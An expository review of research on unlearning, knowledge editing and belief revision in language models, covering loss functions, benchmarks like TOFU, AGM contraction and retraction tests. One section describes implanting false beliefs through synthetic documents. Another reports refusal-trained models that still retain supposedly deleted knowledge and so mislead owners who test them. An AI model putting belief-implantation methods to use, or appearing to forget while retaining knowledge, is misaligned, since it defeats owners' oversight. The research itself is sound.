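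Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, their ε equals the divergence left by the best possible shift, plus a term that grows with the fourth power of the number of deleted items and shrinks with the cube of the size of the data set. Their method is therefore nearly as good as any shift, but ε can still be large because a shift moves a distribution without changing its shape, and losing data usually makes a posterior wider. Suppose you estimate a length from 100 equally precise measurements, starting from a flat prior, and then delete 50. The posterior should become about 1.4 times as wide, and no shift can bring ε below roughly 0.1. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can't recover the retrained posterior exactly.

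In their experiments, how successful the deletion appeared depended on the measure. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and removed all 5,000 training images of aeroplanes. The original network misclassified 19% of those images, the shifted one 74%, and a retrained one all of them. By that measure the deletion was largely successful, but their estimate of ε fell by only about 0.5%. Because this is an estimate of an upper bound, the true ε may have fallen further, but the estimate isn't enough to certify that the aeroplanes' influence has gone.

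Other guarantees let a developer choose ε in advance. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) compares its own method with two of them, Descent-to-Delete and Langevin Unlearning. Both certify that the released model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a retrained one, which means roughly that any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely with one model as with the other, apart from a small probability δ. Both add random noise to hide any remaining trace of the deleted records, and Langevin Unlearning requires the developer to set the amount of noise when training begins. The original theorems cover requests to delete one record, or a fixed number of records, at a time. Both methods also continue training on the retained data, which dividing out a likelihood was meant to avoid.

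## Editing and unlearning facts in a model's weights

A language model stores weights rather than a list of hypotheses with probabilities, so data can't be removed by dividing those probabilities by a likelihood. The ideal for unlearning is still much the same as the leave-data-out posterior. Xu and colleagues define it by comparison with a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Training involves random choices, so two retrained models will differ. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as retrained ones, which is a stricter test than giving the same answers to a list of questions.

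Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, and many people who ask for a fact to be changed or removed don't identify any training data. Someone who wants a company to remove a claim about her, for example, can seldom name the documents it came from. Engineers therefore adjust the trained model's weights until its answers change.

### Pushing an answer down

Ordinary training measures a model's error on some text, known as the loss, and repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces it. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, goes the other way on the forget set. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after question x, gradient ascent minimises

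L_ascent = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to Lyon as the birthplace of a little-known novelist. A model that had never read about her might give Lyon 0.02, because her name is French and Lyon is a large French city. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability past 0.02. At one in a billion, the model is sure she wasn't born in Lyon, rather than ignorant of where she was born, and no evidence supports that certainty. The same weights are also used for other facts, so the model's general ability suffers too.

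Most methods therefore add a second term to protect the retain set, as Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlearners Can Lie*. Gradient difference uses ordinary training on the retained data:

L_difference = L_ascent + λ × average of −log π(y | x) over the retain set

λ sets the weight of retention relative to forgetting. The KL-regularised variant replaces the second term with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions on the retain set and the new model's. This trains the model to keep its original predictions on that set, including their uncertainty, instead of fitting the retained text more closely.

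Variational Bayesian unlearning also uses a divergence, but this one compares distributions over parameter settings and determines how far the deletion should go. By contrast, a divergence between predictions on retained text does not specify what the model should predict about the deleted fact.

Negative preference optimisation slows the push as it succeeds. Let ρ be the present probability of a forget-set answer divided by its probability under the original model, and let β be a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss is

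L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + ρ^β) over the forget set

The method's loss can't fall below 0. Each example changes the weights as it would in gradient ascent, but scaled by 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β), where ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. This factor is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 when the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. The method does less damage than gradient ascent, but its loss is still lowest when the answer has zero probability.

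Xu and colleagues report that this gave a better balance of forgetting and general ability than gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors. Increasing the weight on the retain set improved both at first, but further increases made forgetting worse. They also report that in one comparison, gradient difference suppressed the forget set strongly but scored badly on privacy, because the resulting model differed too much from one that had never seen the data. Presumably, if a model is unusually unlikely to give an answer, people can infer that someone tried to remove it.

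Two other approaches affect the answer's probability only indirectly. RMU pushes the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, towards a fixed random pattern on the forget set and holds them steady on the retain set. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set.

### What an edit leaves unspecified

A typical knowledge-editing request consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*. Engineers can briefly train the model on a sentence stating that fact or use a method such as AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights. They usually want related beliefs to change too, such as how many albums she has released.

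*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 open problems, several of which concern what a model should believe after an edit. The right response to an edit depends on the model's background beliefs. For example, "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is some evidence for it. The apple makes the claim certain if it was the last unexamined object in the world and every raven so far was black, but it hardly matters if billions of objects remain. Two agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact. To judge an edited model, one would have to know what it believed beforehand, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had checked this.

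A new fact can also fit several possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they may both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Denying an old fact creates the same ambiguity. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new home could be in many places, and there is little reason to prefer one.

An editing dataset may also omit context, for example by pairing "The Space Needle is in" with "London" without any source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person told this would want to know who said so. Developers may want a model to accept any correction from them but resist false ones from untrustworthy users, and the two phrases alone don't show who is making the correction.

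An agent that traced every consequence of every new fact to keep its beliefs consistent would have no time for anything else, so it's reasonable for it to stop early, as people do. Comparisons of editing methods rarely hold the amount of computation constant, which makes it hard to tell whether one method produces more consistent beliefs because it is better or just because it uses more computation.

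In *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, Hase thinks unlearning a claim should lower a model's confidence in it to "appropriate uncertainty". If a model unlearns who was prime minister in 2020, its beliefs about how many men have held that office and who was deputy prime minister may also have to change. Neither belief clearly belongs in the forget set or the retain set. Hase knew of no unlearning papers that test for such desirable side effects.

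### A test against a Bayesian

Hase and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by using synthetic data for which they could calculate the right answer. They took about 100,000 facts from the database Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of noisy sentences about them. Some properties made others more likely. For example, a person's place of education affected their probable occupation. They then trained an 83-million-parameter language model on these sentences alone until it had memorised over 90% of the facts.

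Their ideal Bayesian agent learns by counting. If n_o sentences give object o for a particular subject and relation, its probability for o is

p(o) = (1 + n_o) / sum over all objects k of (1 + n_k)

For an occupation, the agent averages over the places where the person may have studied:

p(job) = sum over schools of p(job | school) × p(school)

An edit counts as many new sightings of one sentence, either 1,000 or just enough to raise its probability to 0.95. The researchers trained the language model on the same sentence and compared its answers with the Bayesian agent's in 5,000 cases. In the cases where the edit should also have changed a dependent fact, the two agreed as follows:

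| Question | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation, for another subject | 91% | 90% |

The model learned the new sentence but almost never inferred what followed from it. In one case, an edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer didn't change to match. The model also didn't reliably accept the edited sentence when "is true" was added to the end.

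This is a 2024 baseline for a very small model, and Hase and colleagues expected that larger models might do better. They also attribute the failure to how models are trained in general. Neither predicting fixed text nor matching fixed human ratings teaches a model to revise its beliefs, so a few more training steps on one sentence may not draw on any ability to do so.

### When incoherence is a fault

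Ordinary models don't come with a matching Bayesian agent, so a test needs some other way to read their credences. Hofweber and colleagues turn their idea of comparing assent with dissent into a formula. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", then add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and all the ways it might dissent:

cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent)

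If a model assents with probability 0.6 and dissents with probability 0.2, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The formula ignores the remaining 0.2, perhaps for a reply that avoids the question. It also excludes replies such as "I am certain that p", so that the model's stated confidence can still be compared with its credence. The formula measures only the belief that a model reveals in its answers, and would fail for a model that lies.

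One argument that a model's credences should obey the laws of probability is based on accuracy. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. Its total squared distance from the truth is 0.45 if p is true and 0.65 if p is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would be more accurate in both cases, with distances of 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved in 1998 that for any set of credences that violates the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate whatever the truth is.

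The argument applies only to systems that aim at truth, so Hofweber and colleagues think that models trained to be truthful should be coherent, even after an edit, but that models that have only learned to imitate incoherent text need not be. By this standard, the small model in the Bayesian test was not required to be coherent, since it had only learned to predict noisy sentences. A commercial assistant would be, so the same gap between an edited fact and its consequences would count as a fault.

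### How far a change spreads

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how changes to facts spread in 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o arrange facts from biology, economics, history and physics into hierarchies. One runs from the DNA double helix, through its effect on molecular biology, down to the date of its discovery. They changed facts at each level with AlphaEdit and with the unlearning method ReLearn, using up to 10,000 training examples, then questioned the models about the targeted facts and neighbouring ones.

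On open-ended questions, the researchers found that editing caused more unwanted changes to related facts than unlearning did (35% against 15%), while unlearning more often left the old fact incompletely forgotten (35% against 20%). Edited models also contradicted themselves more often than unlearned ones (30% against 12%). For example, a model might call Paris the capital of Germany in one answer and the capital of France in another. Models often still gave the old fact when a question reversed the relation.

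These figures need caution because many of the changes barely took hold. After ten training examples, one Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 25% accuracy on the updated facts with AlphaEdit and 16.7% with ReLearn. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The paper is also inconsistent about whether edits spread too far mainly near the top or the bottom of a hierarchy. The researchers used ReLearn to install a replacement fact, so the study can't show whether a model returns to uncertainty when nothing replaces the old one.

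The method also affects which facts survive. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that before unlearning, models recall a fact more easily if it has strong links to others, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After a method that overrides the old answers with substitutes, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a KL term, they were negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25. The proposed explanation is that well-connected facts share weights, so each step to unlearn one also damages the others. Which facts survive then depends on how the model stores them, while a Bayesian would keep the beliefs that the remaining evidence supports.

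### Working out the deleted fact

Even when a model no longer affirms a fact, it may know others that imply it. For example, it may have unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still know that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, test for this by asking an unlearned model about related claims, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as options. They measure its uncertainty by entropy:

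H = −(sum over the three options of p × log₂ p)

In one test of unlearning, researchers collected the claims to which a model answered "yes" with an entropy of at most 1, then asked a stronger model whether the deleted fact followed from them. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when two share it equally. The researchers found that standard tests overestimated forgetting, and that even related facts the model held with little confidence could reveal the deleted fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) proposes a benchmark for the same problem, built from six forms of logical inference.

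*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for stopping a model from inferring a deleted fact from others it still knows. In the Harry Potter novels, Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, and a model can infer this from two facts: Arthur is Ron's father, and Arthur is Ginny's father. Removing either fact breaks the chain. The method searches for such chains and gives each fact a score that rises with the model's confidence in it. It then deletes the set of facts with the lowest total score that breaks every chain it found. On two models with about 30 billion parameters, this produced much deeper forgetting than deleting the target fact alone, and did less harm than deleting every supporting fact. The search also has to examine the model's internals, because some chains run through people or things that the model doesn't mention in its answers.

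Whether to cut these chains depends on the purpose of the deletion. Suppose a developer retrained the model without the passages that call Ron and Ginny siblings. The model would still learn that Arthur is their father, and should still conclude that they are siblings. So the inference is correct by the standard of the leave-data-out posterior, and deleting the facts about Arthur removes beliefs whose evidence nobody withdrew. But if the aim is to remove a private or dangerous fact, it doesn't matter which evidence supports it.

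### Removed or only suppressed

A model may also still store the deleted fact itself. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models that had unlearned parts of TOFU produced the forgotten keywords again after further training on harmless data. This happened whether the unlearning method was gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or SCRUB. Sentences with the same grammatical form as the deleted ones restored more than text on the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, text on the topic restored nothing, whereas grammatically similar sentences restored the keywords after a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the keywords soonest, but grammatically similar sentences could still restore all of them. It is hard to see how a model could recover specific facts from harmless text unless its weights still held some trace of them.

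Further training changes the model, however, so the test arguably examines a new model instead of the unlearned one. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by changing only the prompt. Unlearning appears to work partly by shifting the model's attention away from key words in a question, and emphasising those words brings back some of the supposedly deleted knowledge.

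Refusal training is the clearest case of suppression. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained to say "I don't know" when asked about certain material still did well on multiple-choice questions about it. An owner who tested for deletion by asking the agent directly would be misled.

### Whether a model believes an implanted fact

Editing raises the opposite worry, that a model may repeat its new fact without believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit with synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that assume the fact is true.

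One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether it would use the fact without a reminder. Models that had received the fact through documents or a prompt generally did, while models edited with AlphaEdit performed poorly. The researchers then challenged the beliefs, for example by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false, or by having a second model argue against it for four turns. Models often abandoned beliefs that came from a prompt but kept most of those that came from documents. In a separate test on a reasoning model, extra time to think made almost no difference.

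Even after training, models did not consistently treat implausible facts as true. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish true from false statements using a model's internal activations. The probes could detect most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events.

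More recent work has tried to get the same effect by putting facts in the context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic documents to accept whatever facts the prompt lists. These models believed the facts more firmly than ordinary models do, but abandoned them more readily when challenged repeatedly than models with the facts trained into their weights.

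Synthetic documents provide much of the context that Hase and colleagues found missing from ordinary edits, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents mattered a great deal, and that paraphrases of a single description worked less well. Because the documents all come from one invented description, a Bayesian who knew their origin would count them as a single source, although to the model they resemble many sources that agree.

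### Uncertainty or a new answer

A model that returned to uncertainty about the novelist's birthplace would spread probability over French cities, with a little for other countries. Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on questions about hazardous biology, and their results suggest that existing methods rarely produce anything like this.

Some models invented an answer. For example, when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, a model unlearned with RMU made up a description. A model unlearned with negative preference optimisation produced strings of repeated tokens instead.

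Multiple-choice accuracy can hide these failures. A model can score 25% on four-option questions because it is evenly divided among the options or because it confidently picks wrong answers three times in four. Gu and colleagues therefore added a fifth option, "I don't know". Models trained with gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation chose it often, as an honestly ignorant model would, but they chose it about as often when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". When the option appeared in random positions, the model trained with negative preference optimisation chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the remark about the weather 18%, close to the 20% expected from chance.

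The entropy of these models' first token also fell sharply, because they put most of the probability on a few tokens, some of them rare or irrelevant. Hofweber and colleagues' formula could fail to reflect this. If "yes" and "no" each had a probability of one in a million, the formula would give a credence of 0.5, the same as for a model that gave each a probability of one half.

RMU avoided such extreme predictions, but in its written answers the model declined to answer or admitted uncertainty on only 1.4% of the questions, slightly less than the original model's 1.9%. Hase and colleagues had warned that a model can express uncertainty in its token probabilities or in what it writes, and that changing one may not change the other.

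Adding refusal training to RMU raised the refusal rate to 63%, but the rate fell to 26% after a simple follow-up. Gu and colleagues did better with their own method, ReVa, which steers the model's activations on the forget set towards the pattern seen when the model refuses. Adding ReVa to RMU gave a refusal rate of 61%, which fell to 45% after the follow-up. Adding it to another method, BLUR, gave rates of 64% and 63%. But these models chose "I don't know" on fewer than one in ten multiple-choice questions.

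Consistently refusing to answer is safer than inventing an answer, but a Bayesian would do neither. A model that has lost the novelist's birthplace should still assign a higher probability to France than to Peru. Language models often make things up about unfamiliar subjects, so a model retrained without the data might also invent a birthplace. Only a comparison with such a model would show how much of the invention comes from unlearning. Methods that lower an answer's probability, scramble activations or reward refusals don't use the probabilities the model would have had without the data, so the model would end up with those probabilities only by luck.

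## Withdrawing evidence that stays in the context

A user can take back a recent statement by telling the agent, which is simpler than changing the model's weights. Both messages then remain in the agent's context, so it has to work out which of its conclusions depended on the withdrawn statement. Logicians and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for all-or-nothing beliefs rather than degrees of belief.

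### Giving up a belief without denying it

The dominant theory of belief change is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, the model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. No real agent believes everything its beliefs imply, so Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the agent is committed to believing. The set can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing. Revision adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it. Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.

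A retraction calls for contraction. When the user planning a dinner takes back her message about a guest's nut allergy, she tells the agent nothing new about what the guest can eat. So the agent should stop believing in the allergy, but it would be dangerous to conclude that the guest can eat nuts. Its credence in the allergy should return to roughly what it was before the first message, not drop to 0.

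Removing p may require removing other beliefs that imply it. Suppose an agent believes that a parcel left on Monday and that parcels take two days, and so expects this one on Wednesday. To give up the arrival date, it must also give up the departure date or the delivery time, and logic doesn't determine which. In the AGM model, the candidates are the subsets of K that don't imply p but would if any other belief from K were added. A selection function picks the best of these subsets, and the agent keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen ones share. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so the agent would usually give up a fact about one parcel before a general rule about parcels.

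Contractions of this kind satisfy six postulates, and any operation on K that satisfies all six is a contraction of this kind. Five of them are fairly tame. The result must contain its own logical consequences, must not contain p (unless p is a logical truth), and must not contain anything new. It must equal K if p wasn't in K to begin with, and it must be the same for any two sentences that are logically equivalent. The sixth postulate, recovery, limits how much the agent may lose. If it removes p and then adds p back, it must regain everything it believed before:

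K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

This seems right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there after all.

### Cleopatra's children

In one well-known counterexample to recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, along with her beliefs about the son and daughter. Then a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only source for either was a novel.

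The problem arises because K contains all the logical consequences of the reader's beliefs. While she believed in the son, she was also committed to "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its second half is. Giving up the belief that there was a child never forces her to drop this conditional. If her remaining beliefs together with the conditional implied that there was a child, the remaining beliefs alone would imply that either there was a child or the conditional is false. The conditional is false only if there was a child and no son, so the remaining beliefs would already imply a child. The conditional is therefore in each of the largest subsets and remains after the contraction. When she then hears that there was a child, the conditional restores her belief in the son, and a matching conditional restores her belief in the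 daughter.

A Bayesian reader who divided out the likelihood of the book would avoid this. Doing so removes the book's support for everything in it, including the conditional, so learning that Cleopatra had a child then raises the reader's credence in a son only as far as their background knowledge warrants. AGM contraction removes a sentence rather than a piece of evidence, so other beliefs that rested on the same evidence can remain.

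Belief bases are the main alternative. A base contains only the sentences that an agent accepts independently, and the agent derives its other beliefs from them. The reader's base has two entries, the son and the daughter. Each implies that Cleopatra had a child, so withdrawing that belief means removing both, along with the conditional, which was only derived from them. Adding "Cleopatra had a child" to the empty base then gives the reader only that belief and its consequences. Recovery fails for belief bases, which is an advantage in this case.

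A base also records, at least roughly, where beliefs come from. Suppose two agents both believe that a guest is allergic to nuts and that pecan pie is off the menu. The host told the first agent both facts separately. The second agent heard only about the allergy, and inferred the menu from the rule that nobody serves pecan pie to someone with a nut allergy. Both agents have the same K, but if the host withdraws the claim about the allergy, the first agent should still leave the pie off, while the second no longer has any reason to.

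### Conclusions with more than one reason

Computing an AGM contraction can be very slow. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that AGM's operations are co-NP-complete in the worst case, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every input. The theory also gives little guidance on data structures or algorithms. Almeida and Casals recommend revisiting the programs of the 1970s and early 1980s, whose designers had to care about speed. An influential one was the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979.

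Doyle's program stores each belief with its reasons. A reason lists other beliefs that the agent must hold, and sometimes beliefs that it must lack. The program accepts a belief as long as at least one of its reasons is satisfied. When someone withdraws a premise, the program suspends every belief that relied on it, checks their other reasons, and restores the beliefs that still have a satisfied reason. It also rejects circular support, so it drops two beliefs that support only each other.

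Suppose the dinner agent ruled out pecan pie because of the guest's allergy and because the oven is broken. If the user withdraws the claim about the allergy, the pie stays off the menu because of the oven. The agent would drop a plan to buy the guest a separate dessert if the allergy was the only reason for it. Withdrawing evidence can also restore a conclusion. If the agent had meant to serve satay unless somebody was allergic to nuts, withdrawing the claim puts the satay back on the menu.

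The program has no degrees of belief, so it rejects the pie as firmly with one reason as with two. A Bayesian would often become less confident after losing a reason, as the urn agent does when it loses a red ball. Both have to check the remaining reasons before changing a conclusion. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) has a language model record which conclusions depend on which reasons during a conversation, so that software can process a withdrawal without calling the model again. Without such a record, a model has to find the remaining reasons in the text.

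### Adding a premise

Early tests of belief revision in language models mostly added information. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Belief-R from an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne had run on people. The model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. The model then reads a third premise. When this premise is "if the library stays open then she will study late in the library", most people wonder whether the library is open and answer that she may or may not study late. When it is "if she has textbooks to read then she will study late in the library", they keep their original answer.

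Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and averaged each model's accuracy on cases where people change their answer and cases where they keep it. The best models scored about 50%, which a model could match by never changing its answer. Models that were better at updating were generally worse at keeping answers that should stay. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

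The scores are low partly because the question asked what "necessarily" followed from the premises. In classical logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, so it still follows that she will study late, whatever the third premise is. Some models that scored near zero on updating may have been applying that logic, while the annotators who set the correct answers used common sense about libraries.

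Later tests removed premises as well. *DeltaLogic* (2026) made small edits to logic problems and found that some small models kept their stale answers, some defaulted to "unknown", and others revised mostly correctly but changed a few answers that should have stayed. But whenever DeltaLogic removed the support for an answer, the correct response became "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after every removal would have passed that part of the test.

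### Withdrawing a candidate's priority

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, added the missing case, in which a reason for an answer is withdrawn but the answer should stay the same. Their simplest task, SimplePriority, has three candidates with different scores, one of whom has priority. The model should choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. If A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, the model should choose B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. The model should still choose B, because B has the highest score.

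In a matching case, B swaps scores with another candidate, A, so that A has 9 and B has 7. The model should again answer B first, but switch to A once B loses priority. The withdrawal and the correct first answer are the same in both cases, so the scores alone determine whether the second answer should differ from the first. The original evidence and the model's first answer remain in the context throughout.

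Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models got essentially every first question right. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change but only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. The researchers also ran a version in which the model wrote a brief reason before its second answer. The table shows percentage accuracy after the withdrawal.

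| Model | Should stay, answer only | Should change, answer only | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 99.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.2 | 98.9 | 60.6 | 99.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 92.6 | 9.0 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.2 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
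| Qwen3 32B | 97.8 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7 | 55.8 | 97.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.2 | 99.9 | 86.0 | 99.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 99.8 |
| Mean | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |

Hardly any of the models scored near the mean of 46.7%. Three almost never kept the right answer, and two kept it more than 90% of the time. Larger models did better within the Gemma family, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did far better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

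The lowest scores are too low to come from guessing, since a random choice among three candidates would be right a third of the time. We would expect such scores from a model that rules out B and chooses the better of the other two. That model would always be wrong when B still has the highest score and always right when another candidate does. OLMo 3 comes very close to this, scoring 0.2% and 98.9% in the two cases. High scores when the answer should change are therefore weak evidence that a model compared all three candidates again.

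Some of the written reasons contain exactly this mistake. In one case, a candidate called S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models chose X instead, on the grounds that X had "the highest score at 774". They had applied the right rule after leaving S out. The two larger Qwen models kept S in the comparison and answered correctly. (Park and colleagues picked this case because so many models failed it, so it illustrates the error without showing how common it is.)

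In Doyle's terms, the models drop a conclusion when they lose one of the reasons for it. His program would have suspended the choice of B, found that B's score also supports it, and restored the choice.

Writing a reason before answering removed most of the error in several models. The mean rose to 74.5%, or about 90% without OLMo 2 and Mistral. But the smallest Gemma model overcorrected and kept its answer too often. It was right in 97.5% of the cases where the answer should stay the same, but in only 43.2% of the cases where it should change.

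### Movements and logic problems

Park and colleagues adapted three existing datasets in the same way. In bAbI, the model reads reports of people's movements and says where someone is. If Mary went to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the garden report puts her back in the kitchen, while withdrawing the kitchen report changes nothing. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the model decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. The mean accuracies of the ten models, again in per cent, were:

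| Dataset | Before withdrawal | Should stay, answer only | Should change, answer only | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The two logic datasets show the same pattern as SimplePriority, but bAbI doesn't. On bAbI, the models were slightly worse at changing an answer than at keeping one, and the difference disappeared with reasoning. bAbI may differ because a model can answer its questions by finding the last report that hasn't been withdrawn, which makes it less likely to confuse a withdrawn report with a withdrawn conclusion.

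On FOLIO, whenever the answer should change, the new answer is "unknown". A model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100% in those cases and 0% in the cases where the answer should stay the same. Gemma 3 12B came fairly close, with 97.0% and 12.2%. The withdrawn premise may also be irrelevant to the conclusion. Park and colleagues give an example with three premises: every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat, and Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the premise about Anna should leave the model just as sure that Milo is an animal. If models answer "unknown" in cases like this, they are reacting to the withdrawal itself rather than overlooking a second reason for the conclusion.

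The researchers made the 500 FOLIO test problems by rewording and rearranging 24 originals, so the FOLIO figures cover a narrow range of problems. On both logic datasets, many models got the first question wrong, so some of their later errors are ordinary failures of logic. But weak logic can't explain the size of Qwen3 32B's drop on FOLIO, from 82.2% correct before the withdrawal to 40.8% afterward on questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

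On ProofWriter, some models made a different error, which contraction is supposed to rule out. They answered "false" when a statement had lost all its support, though the right answer was "unknown". Qwen3 32B, for instance, wrote that a statement couldn't be derived and then called it false. The prompt's wording may partly explain this. It asked whether the statement followed from the remaining facts and rules, and "false" is a natural answer to that question when the statement doesn't follow.

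### Instructions, attention and training

Instructions helped the models only a little. Park and colleagues gave five of them instructions such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." In cases where the answer should stay, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four datasets, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful and accurate. On SimplePriority the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement there had little to do with explaining what a withdrawal means. On FOLIO both kinds of instruction slightly lowered accuracy.

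The researchers also tried to find out which parts of the conversation the models were using. A model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention from the last input token, where the model begins its response, to either the original evidence or the model's own first answer. If seeing its first answer had prompted a model to change it, hiding that answer should have raised accuracy. In the SimplePriority cases where the answer should stay the same, hiding the first answer raised mean accuracy across nine models by only 0.9 points, while hiding the evidence lowered it by 12.3. The effect of hiding the first answer again went in opposite directions for different models, with the smallest Qwen model gaining 22 points and the smallest Gemma model losing 18.

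On FOLIO, blocking either part or both hardly changed the mean. On bAbI, blocking both lowered the score by 39.3 points when the answer should stay the same. These results support few conclusions because the tokens in between had already incorporated information from the blocked text and could pass it on. The baseline figures also came from a separate run with different first answers.

Training worked much better. Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models on correct answers to the second question, using 500 to 1,000 examples from each dataset. When the answer should stay the same, mean accuracy rose by 44.5 points on SimplePriority, 36.1 on FOLIO, 53.2 on ProofWriter and 31.5 on bAbI. All five models ended up above 98% on SimplePriority.

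Little of this carried over from one task to another. Models trained only on SimplePriority improved by 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, again in cases where the answer should stay the same, and Llama got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. The models may have learned shortcuts. In SimplePriority, the right answer after a withdrawal is always the candidate with the highest score, so a model could get full marks by choosing that candidate whenever the question is repeated, without identifying which reason was withdrawn.

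### Larger models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the largest commercial models. They would probably do well on SimplePriority, since Qwen3 32B nearly solved it without writing any reasoning and several smaller models did so with a sentence or two. Their performance on the logic problems is harder to predict. Even with brief reasoning, Qwen3 32B was right in only 62.6% of the FOLIO cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 95.2% of those where it should change. Models that reason at length might close that gap, but Park and colleagues allowed only a short explanation.

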